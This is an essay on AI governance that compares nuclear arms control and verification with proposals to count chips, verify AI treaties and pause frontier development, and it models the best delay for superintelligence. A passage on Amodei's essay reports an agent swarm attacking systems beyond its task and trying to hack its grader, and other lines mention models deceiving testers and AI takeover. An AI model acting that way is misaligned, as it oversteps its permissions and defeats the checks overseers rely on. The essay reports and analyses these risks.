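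A leader could also give a laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power. Both sides would keep to the pact out of self-interest, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between them. A leader that is 90 days ahead has little to offer, because the laggard could soon discover most of it alone.

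## Whether an agreement to hold back could be reached and checked

Two rivals who would both rather hold back must still agree on terms, and each needs a way to catch the other cheating. Governments first tried to reach such an agreement on nuclear weapons in 1946 and failed. In 1968 they settled for the much narrower Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries still keep to.

### From Bohr's appeal to the Baruch Plan

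The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished and to start talks on controlling it together. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left the second meeting believing he had made an impact, but he had mostly persuaded Roosevelt that he might be a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test did come four years after the first American one.

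The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not work, because countries would be running plants useful for both electricity and bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than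 on immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

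Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. In July, during the talks, it exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither side expected an agreement.

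Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan would have failed for any of several reasons. American leaders wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and few worried about an arms race they thought was more than a decade away. General Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Baruch's long fight over the veto was probably pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission.

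Even with better diplomacy, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced a deal, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides of equal strength. The case against the Baruch Plan is therefore strong, but much of it is specific to Stalin and the circumstances of the time. The difficulty of inspecting a rival without making it easier to attack applies just as much to AI data centres.

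### The bargain that held

After 1946 governments sought more limited agreements. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviets rejected the idea within two weeks, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. In 1958 both countries stopped nuclear tests without any inspections, but the Soviets resumed them in 1961. The two countries then tried to ban all tests, but could not agree on how many visits inspectors would need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets would accept three. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the treaty in less than two weeks, because each side could already detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory.

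The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer. Asterisk describes the two superpowers as tacit partners who began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965 because they worried that many more countries would get the bomb. The hardest question was West Germany. The Soviets feared that a proposed NATO nuclear fleet would give Germans a say over the bomb. The Americans dropped the plan, and the Soviets accepted that American weapons could stay in Germany under American control.

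The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear sites. In return, those countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and the superpowers pressed their allies harder not to build weapons.

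In *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND compared the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else. For AI, they infer that a rival will not accept a plan that locks in another country's lead, and that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

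That explanation fits the dates well, but the treaty succeeded partly because it required little of the countries that designed it, which kept their weapons. The treaty is a good precedent for a deal in which the United States and China stop other countries from building dangerous AI, but a poor one for a deal in which they stop themselves. Trager (2022) accepts this limit in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writing that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks a few states might have to keep a dangerous technology so that they have a reason to police it.

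Trager's rule is too strong, because the powerful have limited themselves when they could count what the other side had and both already had far more than they needed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles and agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total, and to let each other's inspectors live outside their missile factories. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. It is much less clear that an AI company or government will ever think its AI is powerful enough.

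### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Most of the agreements between the United States and Russia have since collapsed. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) described arms control as "at a low ebb" even before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had stopped inspecting missile bases under the treaty in March 2020 because of Covid, and never resumed. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, and China, which was never part of these deals, is expanding its own.

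The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in better shape, since only North Korea has left it. But its members could not agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation still serves the interests of the United States, Russia and China, but that competition among the three has made it harder to sustain. These failures are evidence that an agreement can last for decades and still end when relations between its members go bad, and an AI treaty meant to be permanent could end the same way.

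### What makes a nuclear promise checkable

Negotiators drew much of the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology, and they adopted the rules that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable ones. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most nuclear crises were disputes over where that line lay.

Enrichment has no natural point at which it becomes military. Engineers measure the effort in *separative work*. They assign uranium with a share *x* of uranium-235 a value per kilogram of V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The separative work is the total value of the enriched product and the leftover uranium, called tails, minus the value of the uranium that went in. The table assumes that the tails contain 0.3 percent uranium-235.

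| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 218 kg | None |
| Power-station fuel (4%) | 24 kg | 66% |
| Some research-reactor fuel (20%) | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| Uranium at 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |

Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent is two-thirds of the work of making bomb material, because it removes the first 190 or so kilograms of unwanted uranium and leaves little to remove after that. A plant that would need a year to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium would need about four months starting from power-station fuel, and about nine days starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent.

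Since the same machines can make fuel or bomb material, inspectors mostly count uranium and plutonium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Further enriching about 670 kilograms of 4 percent fuel would yield that much, and a large power station takes in around 20 tonnes of fuel a year, enough for some 30 bombs. So inspectors compare a plant's records with what they measure, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits.

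Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain why fissile material gets so much attention. A country can assemble a weapon unnoticed in a small laboratory, but making fissile material takes large plants or gives off detectable traces. If inspectors can account for the material, they don't have to find the laboratory.

The system has failed badly when a country hid whole sites. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities while it pursued a bomb elsewhere, and they learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog find that detection has usually improved this way, in jumps after a crisis.

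Inspectors also need continuous access. Before the 2025 strikes on Iran, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched a little further. For months after the strikes, the agency could not verify where the uranium was.

### Counting chips

OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and Demis Hassabis has also cited the agency as a model, as AI Frontiers notes. Such an agency would need something to count, and advanced chips are the best candidate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can control computing hardware in a way they can't control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced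 chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips themselves. The largest data centres also need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two limits of chip controls. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors can't find hidden ones with a radiation detector. The controls are also weaker once someone has released a model's weights, a danger with no close nuclear parallel.

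AI inspectors could still do what nuclear inspectors do about hidden workshops, which is to monitor an earlier stage that is harder to hide. Copying a model is as hard to detect as assembling a bomb, but training the most capable models takes a lot of equipment for a long time. Under a treaty, inspectors would therefore have to detect dangerous models before their training was finished.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A company with 100,000 of these chips would need about nine and a half months. The site would draw something like 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it.

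Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips in a building that draws 14 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data centre. The chips would need almost eight years to train the model. Cheating on this scale looks too slow to be worth the risk unless training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that pace, the same model would need an eighth as much computing, and the hidden chips could train it in about a year.

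Better algorithms are therefore a more serious problem for a chip treaty than better centrifuges have been for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller, but a bomb still takes many kilograms of material. Nobody knows the smallest amount of computing that could produce a superintelligence. Chips that already exist are also a problem. If the world has ten million advanced chips and inspectors fail to trace 1 percent of them, 100,000 are unaccounted for, as many as the first site in the example holds.

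### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Mauricio Baker studied how governments had verified nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). According to Hatz's summary, he concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as verifying the nuclear treaties that worked, provided that the checks focused on hardware and that people developed the methods and institutions early. Governments have so far done little of this preparation.

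*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a fuller study published by Baker and colleagues in 2025, describes six largely separate ways of checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which could confirm what the chips had been doing without revealing the model. The other three depend on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six to stay hidden. If each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. But a government that can silence its engineers can probably also tamper with its chips, so the true figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that some of the devices don't exist yet.

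Those devices could ease the problem that defeated inspection in 1946. Inspectors visiting a data centre might steal the model's weights or learn how to sabotage the building, and a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to keep them out. A sealed device that reports only whether a training run stayed under a limit reveals much less.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose controls that can stop a training run as well as detect it. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Under "offline licensing", a chip stops working after a set amount of use unless its owner gets a new licence. Another mechanism lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of others, so nobody could combine thousands of them. Governments would also keep a register of chips and check who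 was buying them. Because better algorithms would make any fixed limit on computing out of date, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower it whenever a new model matches an old one's abilities with less computing. They admit that much of the hardware isn't ready, and chips sold before the rules took effect would mostly lack the new controls.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This copies the part of the nuclear system that gives countries access to civilian technology in return for inspections. It could work well on countries that depend on imported chips, but the incentive weakens as China learns to make its own.

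Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, favour a plan they call NPT+, which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on how its owners may use it. They think verified limits on development would address more of the dangers but be harder to achieve. NPT+ needs less inspection of the leading countries, and for that reason it does little to reduce the risk that one of them loses control of its own system.

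MIRI's researchers have made the most far-reaching proposal, a complete draft treaty published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so small users could keep their computers without posing much of a threat. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

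The ban on research addresses the problem of improving algorithms, but it would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily detect a mathematician improving a training method on paper. The MIRI team accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. AI has advanced for another year since they wrote that. The treaty also couldn't recall the capable models whose weights companies have already published.

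*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws on past agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, including cases where members broke the rules. Nuclear treaties were useful without being perfect, so an AI treaty doesn't have to be perfect either, but it does have to expose cheating early enough for the other members to respond. Inspectors have a year to find a secret training run that takes a year, but they might need to find it almost at once if automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one within weeks.

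### Whether China would keep its word

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States would obey an AI agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. It compares China's expected conduct with that of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It adds that China is behind in models and hardware and would therefore gain by slowing everyone else down while it caught up.

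The Soviet Union did cheat on arms treaties, but some violations were much easier to detect than others. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviets eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down. The treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet programme that broke it stayed largely hidden for years. This history is a strong argument against an AI treaty that relies on trust, but a much weaker one against a treaty covering large data centres, which are harder to hide.

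The institute's claim that a pause would favour China also conflicts with RAND's lesson from the Baruch Plan, that countries in second place refuse agreements that keep them there. Both can be right about different treaties, since an unverified freeze favours whichever side cheats, while a well-verified one favours the side that was ahead when it began. China would therefore probably want something in return for a verified freeze, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, and many American politicians would object to either.

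American and Chinese leaders have agreed on at least one limit on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They offered no way to check this, and they gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to hand the decision to AI.

### What governments have offered

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, who wanted international engagement but doubted that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. The federation recommends building norms and confidence step by step. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) is more open to a nuclear-style system, though only for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and tied to physical equipment that somebody can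 monitor. The largest training runs meet that description today.

The most recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call would not require anyone to stop, though sharing warnings could be valuable in itself, as it was between the American and Soviet navies.

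Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year to manage AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is short, but the 1963 test ban took only days to negotiate once both sides wanted it, although their scientists had been discussing how to detect tests since 1958. Guterres can bring governments together, but he can't make any of them accept inspectors.

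U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article objects that the bill's definition would cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress.

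| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would require | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Call | Its signatories, by promise only | Some outside testing and shared warnings | The United States, China, limits and deadlines |
| Guterres's call | Nobody yet | A framework within a year | A text, inspectors and the major powers' consent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | People and companies under US law | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced work | Passage through Congress and any hold over other countries |
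| MIRI's draft treaty | Countries that joined, led by the United States and China | Limits on training and research, with monitored chips | Any government that has adopted it, and some of the technology |

The American bill is the only one of the four that could stop the leading companies without another government's consent. It would also leave the United States holding back alone, so many of its opponents will argue that no president could have survived politically after holding back on the hydrogen bomb. Its sponsors could partly answer that objection by making the ban depend on a similar Chinese law and on inspections of both countries' data centres.

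Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single authority over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The nuclear record supports this, since governments failed to put all atomic energy under one owner but later managed to count missiles and uranium. A comparable first step for AI would be a register of the largest groups of AI chips. The register would not stop anyone from training a model, but a government would need to know where the chips were to enforce any later limit. Starting the count gets harder with every month of chip sales.

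## Whether delay makes the outcome safer

A register of chips, or any other measure to slow AI, is worth having only if people are better off when superintelligence arrives later. People could use the extra time to make it safer, but in the meantime some would die of diseases that it might cure.

### What waiting buys and costs

Safety researchers could use a delay to learn why models deceive their testers and how to train models that don't. Legislators could pass laws and find out whether they work. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Engineers could finish defences, such as the switch to new encryption, before anyone can attack the old systems, which is the aim of differential technological development.

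The main drawback of delay is loss of life. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that served people well might prevent many of those deaths. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that members of his family had died of diseases that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also said that some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation.

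A delay can also increase the danger. If only careful developers wait, careless ones may overtake them. And if companies keep buying chips they aren't allowed to use for training, progress could be very sudden once the delay ends.

### The best delay in a simple model

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that the risk halves with every five years of preparation, which is a fall of about 13 percent a year. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and a safe launch would end those deaths. After a delay of *t* years, the expected share of people now alive who survive is

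0.9925ᵗ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8706ᵗ)

| Delay | Die while waiting | Risk at launch | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 10% | 86.7% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | 5% | 88.1% |
| 20 years | 14.0% | 1.3% | 84.9% |
| 30 years | 20.2% | 0.3% | 79.5% |

The best delay is just under 10 years. Until then, each year of preparation saves more people than die that year. A delay of 30 years is slightly worse than launching immediately.

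If the risk halves only every 50 years, the best delay is zero. A year's wait would cut the risk from 20 percent to 19.7 percent, and 0.75 percent of people would die in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk halves in about 23 years or less. Very fast progress also shortens the best delay. If the risk halved every year, about four years would be enough, because little risk would then remain. Nobody has measured how fast preparation reduces the risk, so the model can't give a date.

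The model also assumes a single careful builder. Suppose a careless rival will launch in three years with a 40 percent risk. The careful builder then does best to launch just before the rival, at a risk of about 13 percent. About 85 percent of people would survive, compared with 59 percent if the rival launched. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley uses similar numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can consider itself the careful one.

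### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below the break-even point of about 97 percent. Bostrom then models cases in which people can wait for the risk to fall. In most of these, the best delay is less than ten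 years. It is longer only if the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace.

Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, the best delay in the example above drops from almost ten years to about two. But the actual rate is now about 0.75 percent, because much of the world's population is young. Over a ten-year delay, 22 percent of people would die at Bostrom's rate, compared with about 7 percent at today's rate, or somewhat more as people aged. His model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

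The best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, which is typical at around 80, should want an immediate launch. Someone with a 0.1 percent chance should want to wait about 24 years. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

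Critics mostly object to what Bostrom chose to count. When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that it ignored much of what living people want, such as their children's survival. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This omission is a serious gap in the surgery comparison, since operating on a patient without asking is a crime.

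Bostrom replied on the forum that he doesn't endorse this way of judging outcomes as the whole truth. He thinks it is worth working out because it could be one of the competing views in a "moral parliament". That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but Häggström worries that politicians will read it as advice.

### Future generations

Both Bostrom's models and the example count only people who are alive now. Deaths from old age do not end humanity, because descendants carry on, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would therefore not treat ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry. For them, the risk of waiting would be that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wiped out humanity first.

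Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent a year. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and halves every five years, the best delay rises from just under 10 years to about 24. If it halves every 50 years, the best delay rises from zero to about 79 years. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely.

Even if future people count, it can be rational to launch AGI before it is certain to be safe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. On that view, the people who decide when to launch could act too soon even if they understood the danger perfectly.

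The example leaves out several other things:

- A launch might go wrong without killing everyone, for instance by leaving a few people with total power over the rest. Some of the LessWrong critics think that would be worse than extinction.
- A safe launch might prevent only some deaths. If it halved the death rate, Bostrom's formula, which counts years of life, would give a best delay of nearly 15 years.
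- Doctors might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait longer.

### Unused chips

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, during which the stock of chips doubles each year and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. When the ban ends, developers will have four times as many chips, and each chip will be able to do eight times as much as before. They could train a model with 32 times the effective computing of the last one. Without the ban, they would probably have reached that point through several smaller steps, and people would have learned from each model's mistakes.

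This is a good argument against a pause that stops only training. It is weaker against delay in general, because unused chips can make progress more abrupt after a pause but can't bring dangerous systems sooner than if there had been no pause. Governments could reduce this jump by limiting chip production or requiring developers to increase the size of their training runs in stages after a ban. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they expected the ban to last.

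Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to try again, while one with strong enforcement could become permanent.

### Amodei's change of position

Amodei's views on slowing down have shifted a great deal. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers that ended with "We have no time to lose". Häggström complained that it treated building more capable AI as the only way forward. Yet Amodei favoured a joint slowdown in Davos that month.

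By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

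He still thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners asked for one, would have "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world. Studying them to prevent such attacks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive and attack, which makes them far more useful to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

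Amodei is probably right that safety researchers would have learned less from a pause in 2023. But governments could have used the time for work that didn't depend on the models, such as registering chips and negotiating inspections, and they now have to do that work in a hurry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He proposes slowing down enough to steer development, and he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

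Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable models.

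| What stops | What carries on | Main danger it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining the next model | Research, and the use and further training of existing models | A more capable model arriving before its safeguards are ready |
| General release | Training and internal use | Misuse by customers and copying by competitors |
| Research use of a new model, for 14 days | Research with older models | AI improving itself faster than people can check the results |

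A company that only stops releasing models can advance just as fast, and outsiders will know less about its progress. Stopping pretraining has a larger effect, but much of the research that improves the next model continues.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

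Both can be right, because they measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with the race between companies. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose customers and much of any lead if its model arrives six weeks late. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will become dangerous. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods while pretraining is on hold, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find, so a six-week delay in pretraining can set AI progress back by less than six weeks.

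Even a delay that hardly changes the date could make the next model safer. Amodei said the delay's main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. Six weeks of good work on either would be useful. The small estimate also means fewer deaths from the delay. Postponing cures by two or three days would lead to at most 340,000 to 510,000 deaths, compared with at most 7 million for six weeks, and the figure would be lower still because new medicines take years to reach everyone.

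Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so the company also had new shareholders to reassure. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so they could check how much it gave up.

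The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up. Each new model would start helping with research later, which would delay its successors. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

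Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver ought to stop. He had taken Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

Limiting compute would slow AI more than either of Anthropic's steps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their compute on making AI more capable. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they don't expect to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean suggest combining a cap, which works immediately,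 with waiting periods, which work better over the long term.

How companies use their compute may matter as much as delay. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from customers to safety researchers without delaying new capabilities. If the company does this early, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent if the initial risk is higher. The best plan Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on guesses about how productive safety research is, but they suggest that a company could wait a long time and gain very little if it didn't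 use the time for safety.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. All three had hurried to finish tests beforehand, which made 1958 the busiest year of testing up to then.

None of the countries that paused testing stopped designing or building bombs. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. Los Alamos also ran a few dozen tiny experiments to check that a bomb couldn't explode by accident. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

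The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months. One explosion, with a yield of about 50 megatons, remains the largest people have ever caused. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviets, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, the most in any year.

This burst of testing resembles the surge that critics of an AI pause expect when chips left unused during the pause are put to work. The laboratories had kept working during the moratorium, so they had new designs ready to test. Like Anthropic's training delay, the moratorium stopped one step while other work continued. It probably held back weapons design more than a pause in pretraining holds back AI, because a radically new bomb needed a full test, whereas AI researchers can try out many new methods on small models.

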